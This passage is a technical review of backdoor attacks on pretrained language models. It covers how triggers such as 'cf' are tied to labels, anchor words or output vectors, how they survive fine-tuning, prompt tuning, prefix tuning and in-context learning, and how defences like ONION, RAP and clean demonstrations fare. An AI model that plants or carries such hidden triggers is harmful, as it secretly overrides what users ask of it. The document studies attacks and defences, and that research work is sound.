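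Triggers can fail to cover both labels even in a two-class task. The three POR-2 triggers all produced the same label on the Twitter dataset after full fine-tuning, but they covered both labels when Du and colleagues used prompt tuning instead. UOR, by contrast, covered both labels of IMDb after full fine-tuning and prompt tuning but only one after P-tuning. The adaptation method can therefore change which label a trigger produces even if the trigger still works.

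Du and colleagues give a similar explanation for why resetting BERT's last layer to random values failed as a defence. They think the earlier layers still connect the trigger to a distinctive output, so a new top layer changes only which label that output leads to. An attacker therefore has to discover the label after the user has deployed the model. Earlier studies gave the model the trigger alone to find the label, but Du and colleagues found that the trigger alone sometimes lands in a different region from a text that contains it. They instead inserted each trigger into a set of ordinary texts and took the most common answer as its label.

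Forcing a particular answer was even harder on tasks with a less regular set of answers. On Swag, where the model picks one of four endings for a passage, the best version of UOR caused an error on 66.1% of questions but produced the attacker's chosen option on only 33.9%. When the task was to label names in text, six triggers produced only three of the classes other than the default "not a name".

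### Tying the trigger to words

The attack of Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, tries to remove the guesswork by tying the trigger to words that the user is likely to choose. The attacker collects anchors, which are words with a positive or negative meaning, and trains the backbone to fill the blank with one of them when the trigger is present:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{x,z}\mathcal L\big(g(z\mid f_p(x);\theta)\big)+\sum_{x',z'}\mathcal L\big(g(z'\mid f_p(x');\theta)\big).$$

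Here $g$ is the backbone and $f_p$ adds a blank to a text. The first sum trains the model to predict the ordinary word $z$ for a clean text $x$, and the second trains it to predict an anchor $z'$ for a triggered text $x'$. The attacker never specifies an output vector. In the four-number example, training on both "good" and "great" as anchors would push the output towards a vector that favours both words over their opposites, such as (0.2, 1.5, −0.1, −1).

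Each meaning has 30 anchors, which come from two verbalizers. The manual verbalizer contains five words that are common in earlier work on prompts. The positive ones are "yes", "true", "good", "real" and "harmless", and the negative ones are "no", "false", "bad", "fake" and "hate". The search-based verbalizer adds 25 words for each meaning. To find them, Mei and colleagues pass long texts with a blank through the backbone and train a simple classifier to predict the class $y$ from the output vector $h$ at the blank:

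$$p(y\mid h)\propto\exp(h\cdot\alpha_y+\beta_y).$$

They then replace $h$ with each vocabulary word's vector and keep the highest-scoring words. This works because the backbone scores words by comparing their vectors with the output vector, so both lie in the same space. The results are only partly intuitive. The positive list includes "applause" and "excitement" but also "clarinet" and "parachute", while the negative list includes "disgusting" and "default".

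Mei and colleagues poisoned the models using Yelp reviews and SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about passages. They inserted "cf" into the middle of 10% of the texts and normally used positive anchors. They then retrained the poisoned models on clean data from six other tasks. The five tasks whose sizes they list have between 2,490 and 10,000 training examples. The next table gives the results for BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. In the Twitter task, the model detects abusive tweets. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in RTE and CB, it judges whether one text follows from another.

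| Task | Clean accuracy, normal BERT | Clean accuracy, poisoned BERT | ASR, normal BERT | ASR, poisoned BERT | ASR, poisoned DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.1% | 89.3% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IMDb | 88.8% | 89.0% | 18.5% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Twitter | 94.3% | 93.9% | 9.2% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| BoolQ | 65.4% | 64.8% | 9.3% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| RTE | 72.3% | 71.8% | 47.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
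| CB | 88.8% | 87.5% | 18.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% |

These success rates count only the attacker's intended answer, so they are stronger evidence than the rates of Xu and colleagues, which count any error. RTE is the least impressive case, because the trigger produced the intended answer on almost half the texts even with a normal model. Five of the six tasks have only two classes. Mei and colleagues propose using more triggers and more groups of anchors for tasks with more classes, but the only such task they tested was CB, which has three.

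The attack does not depend much on how many texts are poisoned. With 1% poisoned, it still succeeded on 98.6% of SST-2, 83.2% of IMDb and 81.1% of Twitter inputs. Negative anchors worked as well as positive ones on SST-2 and IMDb, succeeding at least 99.6% of the time.

Mei and colleagues also tested three defences. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence look unnatural, reduced the attack's success rate to 29.7% on SST-2, but the rate was still 91.5% on Twitter and 100% on IMDb. RAP looks for texts whose predicted class barely changes when the defender adds a disturbance. With RAP, the success rate stayed at 89.5% or higher on all three tasks. T-Miner, which inspects the model itself, detected only one of nine poisoned models.

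### Which anchors do the work

Mei and colleagues varied the attacker's anchors while the user kept the same hand-picked label words. The choice of anchors affected the results more than the amount of poison did.

| Anchors | SST-2 | IMDb | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 99.0% | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| Searched only | 100.0% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Both | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

In the middle row, the trigger controlled every SST-2 review and about two thirds of the IMDb reviews, even though none of the usual label words, such as "good" and "bad", is among the searched anchors. If the user's label words were of this kind, the backdoor had spread from the anchors to words with related meanings. An attacker would then only need to guess roughly what the label words mean, although the IMDb result suggests that this is less reliable than guessing the words themselves.

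Mei and colleagues suspect that the manual anchors did poorly on Twitter because tweets contain so many nonsense words. This explanation is not obvious, since one would expect the manual list to suit Twitter particularly well. It contains "harmless" and "hate", the label words that Xu and colleagues chose for their own hate-speech task.

### Why automatic prompts weakened BToP

Mei and colleagues compared NOTABLE with BToP on templates written by hand and templates found by an algorithmic search. BToP did much worse with the searched templates, while NOTABLE did about as well with both.

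| Task | BToP, manual | BToP, automatic | NOTABLE, manual | NOTABLE, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 15.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Twitter | 93.5% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The NOTABLE paper's explanation is that BToP poisons the embedding of the blank, which a different template can easily disturb, while NOTABLE ties the trigger to its anchors inside the encoder, the stack of attention layers. The paper supports this by training the backdoor with parts of the model frozen. With the embedding layer frozen, NOTABLE's attack success rate was still at least 99.5% on SST-2, IMDb and Twitter. With the encoder frozen, it fell to 35.0% on SST-2, 13.7% on IMDb and 14.6% on Twitter, and the last two figures are close to those for a normal model.

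This is good evidence that NOTABLE needs the encoder, but it doesn't show that NOTABLE differs from BToP, because Mei and colleagues didn't repeat the test with BToP. The "embedding" that BToP fixes is the output vector at the blank, after the text has passed through the whole encoder. Training the model to produce that vector changes the attention layers too. Shen and colleagues traced the backdoor in POR, which also uses target vectors, to those layers.

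Xu and colleagues' results also count against the claim that a new template is enough to break BToP. They used four templates per task, with and without extra words and with the blank before or after the text. The average success rate was at least 98.1% on all six tasks, and the largest standard deviation was 3.1 points. Their test was easier, since any of six triggers could cause any error and the users trained on few examples. But if templates mattered as much as Mei and colleagues think, these results should have shown some sign of it.

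A change of label words would explain the fall at least as well. Xu and colleagues kept each task's label words fixed across their templates. Automatic methods like that of Gao and colleagues can search for label words as well as templates, and if the search in this comparison did so, a BToP trigger could have produced the other class. An attacker who wanted "yes" and got "no" would record a failure even though the trigger still controlled the answer. The 15.3% on BoolQ is close to the 9.3% that Mei and colleagues measured on a normal BERT, so it is equally consistent with a trigger that produces the wrong class and one that no longer works. Counting how many answers changed in either direction would show which had happened. NOTABLE would be less exposed to this problem because it favours 30 words with the same general meaning.

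Mei and colleagues also tested NOTABLE against users who train soft prompts by P-tuning, with RoBERTa-large as the backbone. It reached 99.5% on SST-2, 88.0% on BoolQ and 99.9% on Twitter. BadPrompt, which builds its backdoor into a model trained with soft prompts, reached 60.2%, 49.1% and 65.9%. The test conditions favour NOTABLE, because BadPrompt is designed for victims who use the finished model without retraining it, and here the user retrained it on clean data.

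### A poisoned model on the wrong task

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a task-specific backdoor affects a new head trained on an unrelated task. They compared the shares of texts in each class with the trigger ($P$) and without it ($Q$):

$$D_{KL}(P\,|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

The result is zero if the trigger leaves the shares unchanged. It is 2.64 if 14 classes start out equally common and the trigger sends every text to one of them. It was 2.79 for the BERT model that assigned almost every triggered DBPedia text to "animal".

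A BERT model with a backdoor tying the trigger "Trump" to positive film reviews classified 80.84% of triggered DBPedia texts as "album". On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the model with the positive backdoor labelled most triggered sentences "acceptable", while the one with a backdoor tied to negative reviews labelled most of them "unacceptable". Some of the original label's meaning seems to carry over to the new task.

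The news backdoors suggest the same thing. After poisoning BERT to connect "Trump" with one of the four AG News classes, Zhang and colleagues again trained heads for DBPedia.

| Label in the original backdoor | Most common DBPedia class for triggered texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 100.00% |
| Sports | Athlete | 99.99% |
| World | Office holder | 99.94% |
| Science and technology | Animal | 98.87% |

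They conclude that similar meanings are not the root cause, because they see no connection in the last two rows. But "office holder" seems a reasonable match for world news, which is full of politicians, so only "animal" is puzzling. A new head learns from clean texts how to interpret the backbone's output. If the backdoor makes the backbone represent a text as sports news, a head that has learned to recognize athletes will probably classify the text as being about an athlete. This would make the new label partly predictable, though hardly well enough for an attacker to rely on.

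The trigger did not always have this effect. A BART model with the positive "Trump" backdoor gave nearly the same mix of DBPedia classes with the trigger as without it, and scored only 0.03. OPT-1.3B, a larger model, divided clean tweets evenly between real disasters and other subjects but put 98.8% of triggered tweets in one class. On medical texts, the same trigger changed almost nothing. A trigger can also push inputs into one class when the attacker intended no particular label. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to give random wrong answers to triggered news, a new head for film reviews put 99.3% of the triggered reviews in one class.

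Zhang and colleagues reduced these side effects by training the backdoor together with other tasks in which the trigger appears but the labels stay correct:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_b+\frac{1-\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathcal L_c .$$

$\mathcal L_b$ is the loss for the backdoor task, $C$ is the set of other tasks and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With four other tasks and $\alpha=0.4$, the backdoor still worked on at least 99.5% of film reviews in the four main models. On a shop-product sorting task outside those four, one BERT model's score fell from 0.964 to 0.001. The attacker can thus leave a trigger in the output that affects a head for film reviews but not most other heads.

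But even on a closely related task, the attacker did not fully control the label. After this training on IMDb, the models gave the intended label to between 61.5% and 96.1% of triggered SST-2 sentences, depending on the model and label.

### Trained label vectors and free text

Zhang and colleagues left prompt-based learning out of their study, so all these results concern new heads. There is also little direct evidence on soft verbalizers, which replace each label word with a vector that the user trains. Mei and colleagues excluded them, along with verbalizers for generated text.

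In principle, a fixed target vector $v$ should be as effective with a soft verbalizer as with ordinary label words. A soft verbalizer scores each class by multiplying a trained vector $u_c$ with the output at the blank. The trigger makes that output $v$, so every triggered text gets the same scores $u_c\cdot v$ and the same answer. But the attacker would no longer benefit from guessing the label words, unless the user initialized the trained vectors from real words and they stayed close to those words. In the closest experiment, Mei and colleagues gave their poisoned BERT a new head and no prompt, and each of eight triggers still succeeded on at least 98.5% of inputs on SST-2, IMDb and Twitter.

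When a model generates free text, it computes a new vector for each word, so a trigger that fixes the vector at one position determines at most one word. If the trigger forced the same vector at every position, the model would just repeat itself. A generative model that answers a classification prompt with a single label word doesn't have this problem, so the four-number example should still apply to it. For longer answers, the attacker has to train the model to produce the whole response, as in the backdoors that make a model switch to French or agree with a user's mistake. The T5 and GPT-2 models in *The Ripple Effect* can generate text, but Zhang and colleagues gave them classification heads, so those results don't show what the triggers would do to a written answer.

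## Few-shot learning on a poisoned model

"Few-shot learning" can mean either prompt-based fine-tuning or in-context learning, and an inherited backdoor's chances of surviving differ between the two. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, while prompt-based fine-tuning can change all of them, though a few dozen examples may not change them much.

### BToP after a few dozen examples

Xu and colleagues tested BToP, the attack that fixes the output vector at the blank, against prompt-based fine-tuning. They planted the backdoor by continuing to pretrain RoBERTa-large on 30,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on six tasks, using 16 examples per class, or 64 for the harder tasks of detecting fake reviews and fake news.

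| Task | Classes | Examples per class | ASR, average of four templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 2 | 64 | 99.7% |
| Fake news | 2 | 64 | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 2 | 16 | 99.6% |
| IMDb | 2 | 16 | 98.1% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 16 | 99.9% |
| AG News | 4 | 16 | 100.0% |

The average is 99.5% on the looser measure, which counts a success if any one of six triggers changes a correct prediction. The perfect score on AG News therefore doesn't mean the attacker could produce all four labels.

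The training was light. With 16 examples in each of two classes, ten passes over the data make at most 320 updates. Xu and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001, and AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. A weight could move by roughly 0.003 in total. For comparison, models of this kind start pretraining with random weights whose typical size is 0.02.

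But light training can't be the whole explanation. The success rates hardly changed when Xu and colleagues tried up to 128 examples per class, which allows eight times as many updates. NOTABLE's backdoor survived retraining on thousands of examples. The rarity of triggers like "cf" in the user's data probably matters at least as much.

### Misleading phrases in a clean model

Xu and colleagues also searched for phrases that mislead a model nobody has tampered with. They called this attack AToP (adversarial triggers on prompt-based learning). It takes an ordinary RoBERTa-large and sentences $x'$ with one missing word $y$, and looks for the phrase $t$ that minimizes

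$$\mathcal L(t)=\frac1{|\mathcal D'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in\mathcal D'}\log F_O(x',t)_y ,$$

where $F_O(x',t)_y$ is the probability that the clean model gives to the correct word once the phrase is in the sentence. The search starts with random words and replaces them one at a time, using the gradient to estimate which replacement will hurt the model most. It found phrases such as "Email Cancel Send" and "Videos Loading Replay". Xu and colleagues think that leftover website text in the pretraining data taught the model false associations with such words.

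They then fine-tuned clean models with prompts and inserted the phrases into the test inputs, trying three per text. The best set of five-token phrases flipped an average of 49.9% of correct predictions, compared with 17.7% for random strings of the same length. The results varied much more than BToP's. On AG News, the success rate averaged 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points across templates. More training examples weakened AToP but not BToP. Phrases found in RoBERTa-large also transferred to classifiers built on BERT-large, flipping about 41% of their correct predictions.

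Conventional fine-tuning gave a different result. This method adds a classification head that uses the output at the start token, so Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that moved that output as far as possible. After fine-tuning, the five-token phrases flipped only 9.3% of correct predictions on average, hardly more than the 7.0% for random strings.

This suggests that a classifier inherits more of the pretrained model's weaknesses if it stays close to that model. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the blank in its old role, while conventional fine-tuning gives the start token a new role and changes its output drastically. AToP weakens with more examples, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison is not entirely fair. The phrases barely changed the output at the start token, so the search may have failed to find a weakness there. The result also doesn't mean that a new head protects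 against planted backdoors, since POR survives that kind of fine-tuning.

AToP is not a backdoor, because its effect needs no poisoned weights. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used a comparison that makes the difference measurable. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, and recorded the margin $g$, the score of the attacker's label minus that of the original label. With the model as the first subscript (C for clean, P for poisoned) and the input as the second (C for clean, T for triggered), the part of the shift that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

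$$I=(g_{PT}-g_{PC})-(g_{CT}-g_{CC}).$$

In a backdoored version of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's instruction-tuned model, the trigger phrase alone moved the margin by 0.5, and the poisoned weights alone moved it by almost nothing. Together they moved it by 18.7, so the interaction $I$ was about 18.2, or 97% of the total. With AToP, the trigger alone produces the whole effect, $g_{CT}-g_{CC}$. Downloading the model from its official source therefore protects a user against BToP but not against AToP.

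### A backdoor that has to work with any prompt

In-context learning leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, but it makes the attacker's task harder in one respect because the user chooses the prompt's wording, the label words and the examples. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, tested whether a backdoor could work across such choices.

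They took public models and fine-tuned them on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, all written in a single prompt format. The trigger was a random token inserted at a random place, and triggered examples carried the attacker's label. The training objective was

$$L(\hat\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{poison}}}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2 .$$

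The second term keeps the new weights $\hat\theta$ close to the original weights $\theta$, so that the model can still do other tasks. It also helped the backdoor carry over to new prompts. But the GPT-J model with a backdoor for film reviews still lost more than half its score on German-English translation, a drop a user might well notice.

In the main test, Kandpal and colleagues put four solved examples in front of each input and used a prompt that the attacker had not trained on. They counted only answers that matched the attacker's label. The figures in brackets are for the same models without a backdoor.

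| Task | Classes | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| AG News | 4 | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| DBPedia | 14 | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

The two lowest results on DBPedia have different explanations. The smallest model classified only 15% of clean texts correctly with the new prompt, so it could barely do the task. The 2.7B model classified 87% correctly, which means its knowledge of the task carried over to the new prompt but the backdoor mostly did not.

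Kandpal and colleagues also wrote 12 new prompts for film reviews, with questions such as whether to recommend the film or whether it deserved 0 or 5 stars. The attacker had trained the model to answer "Negative" or "Positive" after the word "Sentiment". On GPT-J, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12 prompts, but success varied more on the smaller models. In GPT-J, at least, the trigger seems to produce a negative judgement rather than a particular word, much as NOTABLE's triggers also worked with related label words.

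Prompts with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher attack success rates, and the most accurate prompt for each model had nearly the highest rate. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate is therefore likely to keep one of those most vulnerable to the attack.

Kandpal and colleagues found that one change to the prompt weakened the backdoor. They inserted the trigger into the solved examples but left the labels correct. The attack succeeded less often as they put the trigger into more of the examples, and the effect was stronger in smaller models. But a user can only do this after discovering the trigger.

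Retraining the weights worked better. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-Neo 2.7B on ordinary text without task labels. Fine-tuning on BooksCorpus, a collection of books, cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as for a clean model. Web text cut it to 13%, and Wikipedia articles only to 37%. No matter how long the attacker had trained the backdoor, about 500 training steps were enough, compared with 400,000 for the original pretraining.

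This seems to conflict with the survival of BToP's backdoor, but the training was quite different. Ordinary text trains a generative model on every token, while a classification example trains it on one label word. The attacker's objective also included a penalty that kept the poisoned weights near the clean ones, which may have made this backdoor easier to undo.

### What clean demonstrations do

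Kandpal and colleagues used four examples throughout their main test, so their results don't show how much the examples weakened the backdoor. *BadEdit* (2024) compares prompts with no examples and prompts with two. Its attack directly edits a small part of GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. With two examples in the prompt, the attack's success rate was still 99.95% or higher on SST-2 and AG News.

Two cruder attacks in the same comparison retrained the whole model or some of its layers on 15 examples. On SST-2, their success rate fell to zero in three of four cases when the prompt included examples. In all three cases, the model's clean accuracy was between 49% and 52%, close to chance, so the drop doesn't show that the prompt examples removed the backdoors.

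The strongest evidence that clean examples matter comes from Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*. They poisoned Llama-2 7B with four kinds of trigger, then added five random clean examples per class to the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate before and after adding the examples.

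| Trigger | SST-2 | Emotions in tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% → 17.3% | 30.6% → 7.7% | 99.2% → 39.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% → 60.0% | 40.2% → 7.2% | 100.0% → 2.0% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% → 38.5% | 75.7% → 27.4% | 52.3% → 0.4% |
| Sentence structure | 100.0% → 55.0% | 90.9% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 5.7% |

Five examples per class means 10 examples on SST-2 but 30 on TREC, which may be why most of the TREC backdoors nearly disappeared. Mo and colleagues found that more examples per class generally gave better protection.

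Mo and colleagues attribute the fall in attack success to the model learning the real task from the examples. But some of the fall may have occurred because they had fine-tuned the poisoned models on inputs without examples, so a prompt with 30 examples was unfamiliar. Clean accuracy on TREC also fell with such prompts, from 97.2% to 90.0%, and this loss disappeared when they included examples in the fine-tuning. They did not test whether doing so also restores attack success. If it does, an attacker could prevent some of the fall by training the backdoor on prompts with examples.

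On Llama-3 8B, clean examples gave mixed results against the same four kinds of trigger. The remaining success rates on SST-2 were higher than on Llama-2 for the rare word (57.4%) and the fixed sentence (69.4%), but lower for the biblical style (32.0%) and the sentence structure (45.3%). When the trigger was a rewritten instruction instead of something in the review, the rate fell from 100% to 3.2%. That result does not seem to generalize. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) used a similar trigger in Llama-2 70B, where two examples per class reduced the success rate only from 96.5% to 48.6% on SST-2 and from 83.3% to 64.3% on a hate-speech task. In the chat version of the model, the rate fell from 76.3% to 42.2% on SST-2 and from 45.6% to 28.5% on the hate-speech task.

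Free text was harder to correct. Mo and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model with a backdoor that makes it write negatively about Joe Biden. Five examples of neutral answers on other topics reduced the share of negative responses from 48.6% to 38.2%, compared with 1.1% for a clean model.

### Newer instruction-tuned models

Recent models are no less vulnerable to such backdoors. Zeng and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 18 combinations of task, trigger and poisoning method. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time in 16 of them. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) finds that poisoning instruction data still works on Qwen3, and suggests that larger models can be more susceptible because they are better at recognizing the trigger as a pattern.

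Changing the instructions does not reliably help with these models either. In the prompt-leaking attack of *MetaBackdoor*, the attacker trained the model on ten common system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer writes), and the model later leaked one it had never seen. *BEAT* (2025) tests an agent that acts on what it sees in a simulated environment, with an object as the trigger. With Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the attack still succeeded 65.9% of the time after another model had rewritten the system prompt. The Llama-2 and Llama-3 experiments remain the closest evidence on the effect of clean examples.

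### Poison in the examples

Several attacks with similar names need no poisoned model. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker puts triggers into the solved examples in the prompt. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes tests with 16 examples, in which 8 or all 16 contained the trigger and the attacker's label. Another attack, BadChain, adds a false reasoning step to some of the examples. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lethe* that BadChain requires no access to the training data or the weights.

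A model can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples in its prompt, as *Critical-CoT* (2026) explains, so deleting those examples removes it. An inherited backdoor works without any examples. Adding clean examples can weaken both kinds, and *ICLShield* (2025) uses this method against poisoned examples. The success of such a defence doesn't show whether the backdoor came from the examples or was inherited, but testing the model with no examples in the prompt can.

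*BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attacker who hides the backdoor in the chat template, the text format that wraps a user's messages, without changing the weights. Going from zero to two examples in the prompt raised both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, perhaps because the examples made the task clearer. Replacing the template should remove this backdoor, but not one in the weights.

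## Why prompts trained on a frozen model leave the trigger working

BToP's backdoor survived training that could have changed every weight. With prompt tuning or prefix tuning, the user changes none of the backbone's weights, so survival seems even more likely. The argument has three premises:

1. The weights that turn the trigger into the attacker's output stay the same.
2. The user's data contain no trigger, so the training loss does not penalise the response to it.
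3. The trained prompt changes only the context in which those weights run.

The weights stay the same by definition, provided the user really froze the backbone. The premise about the loss follows from what the user minimises. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, write the goal of prompt tuning as

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(g([P,X_i]),Y_i\big),$$

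where $g$ is the frozen network and $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the user's texts and labels. The sum contains no triggered text. If two prompts do equally well on the user's texts and only one of them disables the trigger, both have the same loss.

But a loss that ignores the trigger does not protect it either. Full fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a rare trigger like "cf", but a soft prompt is part of every input, with or without a trigger. Each training step therefore changes the model's output for triggered text too, and may weaken the backdoor by accident. The premises make the backdoor likely to survive but don't prove that it will, because that also depends on how much a prompt can change the computation inside the frozen network.

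### Attention with a prefix

Take one attention head and one token with the query vector $q$. For each token $j$ of the text, with key $k_j$ and value $v_j$, let $s_j=\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)$. For each prefix key $p_i$ with value $u_i$, let $r_i=\exp(q\cdot p_i/\sqrt d)$. Write $S$ for the sum of the $s_j$ and $R$ for the sum of the $r_i$. Without a prefix, the head's output is $o=\frac1S\sum_j s_jv_j$. With the prefix, it is

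$$o'=\frac{\sum_j s_jv_j+\sum_i r_iu_i}{S+R}=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,b,\qquad \alpha=\frac{R}{S+R},\qquad b=\sum_i\frac{r_i}{R}\,u_i .$$

This is the interpolation given earlier for prefix tuning, except that $\alpha$ replaces $\lambda$ as the prefix's share of attention and $b$ denotes the prefix's contribution.

The attention on text token $j$ falls from $s_j/S$ to $(1-\alpha)s_j/S$. Every text token loses the same fraction, so the ratio between any two of them does not change. A head that gave the trigger nine times as much attention as the next word still does so with any prefix in front.

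This is the main result of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). Full fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can change which parts of the text a head attends to. A prefix can only reduce the text's total share of attention and add something to the output. If the prefix has a single vector, $b$ is the same for every text. With several vectors, $b$ can vary, because different queries can attend more to different parts of the prefix. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the attention on each prefix position was nearly constant whatever the input.

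### One triggered review

Suppose that one head decides whether a review is positive or negative, and let the margin be the positive score minus the negative score. A positive review with the trigger has a margin of −6, so the model classifies it as negative, as the attacker planned. The prefix contributes +2. If the scores are a linear function of the head's output, the new margin is

$$(1-\alpha)(-6)+\alpha\cdot 2=8\alpha-6,$$

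which is positive only if $\alpha$ is greater than 0.75. At $\alpha=0.8$ the margin is +0.4, and the model gets the triggered review right.

The same prefix also acts on clean reviews. A negative review with a margin of −3 ends up at $0.2\cdot(-3)+0.8\cdot 2=+1.0$, so the model now misclassifies it.

| Review | No prefix | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with trigger | −6 | −2.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
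| Negative, clean | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Positive, clean | +3 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 |

The clean negative review flips before the triggered one, and a stronger push would not change this. If $\alpha$ and the contribution are the same for every text, the margins keep their order, so the triggered review can turn positive only after every clean review with a margin above −6 is positive. A constant push therefore lowers accuracy on clean reviews, and training on clean data discourages it. At $\alpha=0.8$, the logistic loss on the clean negative review rises from 0.05 to 1.31.

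A weak backdoor is easier to remove. If the trigger produced a margin of only −2, then at $\alpha=0.55$ the triggered review would move to +0.2, while the clean negative review would stay below zero, at −0.25. So the attacker has a reason to give the trigger a larger effect than ordinary negative words.

The example also assumes that the prefix gets the same share of attention in every text, but $\alpha$ depends on $S$, and a trigger can make $S$ much larger. Suppose $R=4$, and $S=1$ for the clean negative review, which gives $\alpha=0.8$ as before. If the trigger adds 9 to $S$, then $\alpha$ for the triggered review is $4/14$, or about 0.29, and its margin is −3.7, so only the clean review flips. Something like this may happen in a BERT model poisoned with POR, where Shen and colleagues found that the start token attends strongly to part of the trigger in the later layers. A prefix could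 also weaken the trigger with little loss of clean accuracy if its keys happened to match the queries of triggered text, because it would then get more attention there than elsewhere.

### Skills that a prefix can hide

In one test of their theory, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, then adapted it to sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning reached 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not change this.

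Prefix-tuning worked better on a model that already knew the task. A one-layer model with four attention heads was pretrained on equal shares of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. Without a prefix, the model could not tell which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix made it do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could combine two of these skills, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each number occurs.

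Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning and prefix tuning "will not destroy pretrained skills", and a backdoor is a skill in this sense. But a skill can remain in the weights without appearing in the output. Their four-task model sorted in descending order on about 25% of inputs before prefix tuning, and on 0% with a prefix trained for ascending order.

This is weaker evidence against the backdoor's survival than it might seem. The prefix could hide the other three skills because its training data paired the same kind of input with the ascending answer, so the loss penalised every other answer. A user with clean data has no triggered texts with correct labels, so the loss does not penalise the backdoor's answer to them.

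### What changes in deeper layers

The result about relative attention holds exactly only in the first layer, or the lowest layer with a prefix, because the prefix has not yet changed the text's own vectors there. The next layer receives modified vectors, so its relative attention can change.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at token $i$ without a prefix, $\mu$ the prefix's constant contribution and $\alpha_i$ its share of attention at that token. Let $H$ be the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key weights. Up to a constant factor, the second layer's score for how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, before the softmax, is

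$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j .$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ depends on the token that receives attention, so a prefix in one layer can make the next layer attend less to a particular kind of token. The prefix cannot create a new interaction between $t_i$ and $t_j$, but full fine-tuning can, by changing $H$.

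The weaker kind of change might be enough to disable a backdoor. A trigger like "cf" is meant to work in any text, so the attention it attracts should depend mainly on the trigger itself. A prefix that made $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ strongly negative for that token would reduce this attention. The limit that Petrov and colleagues proved therefore doesn't guarantee that a trigger survives in a deep network.

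They give two further reasons to expect limits in deeper models, though neither is a general proof. The trained vectors interact with the text only through attention scores, and all mixing between text tokens still runs through frozen weights. They also compared prefix tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the frozen weight matrices. On the counting task in a four-layer model, LoRA scored 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

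*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits the result about attention in the same way and leaves open whether prefix tuning of a whole network could be equivalent to some change in its weights.

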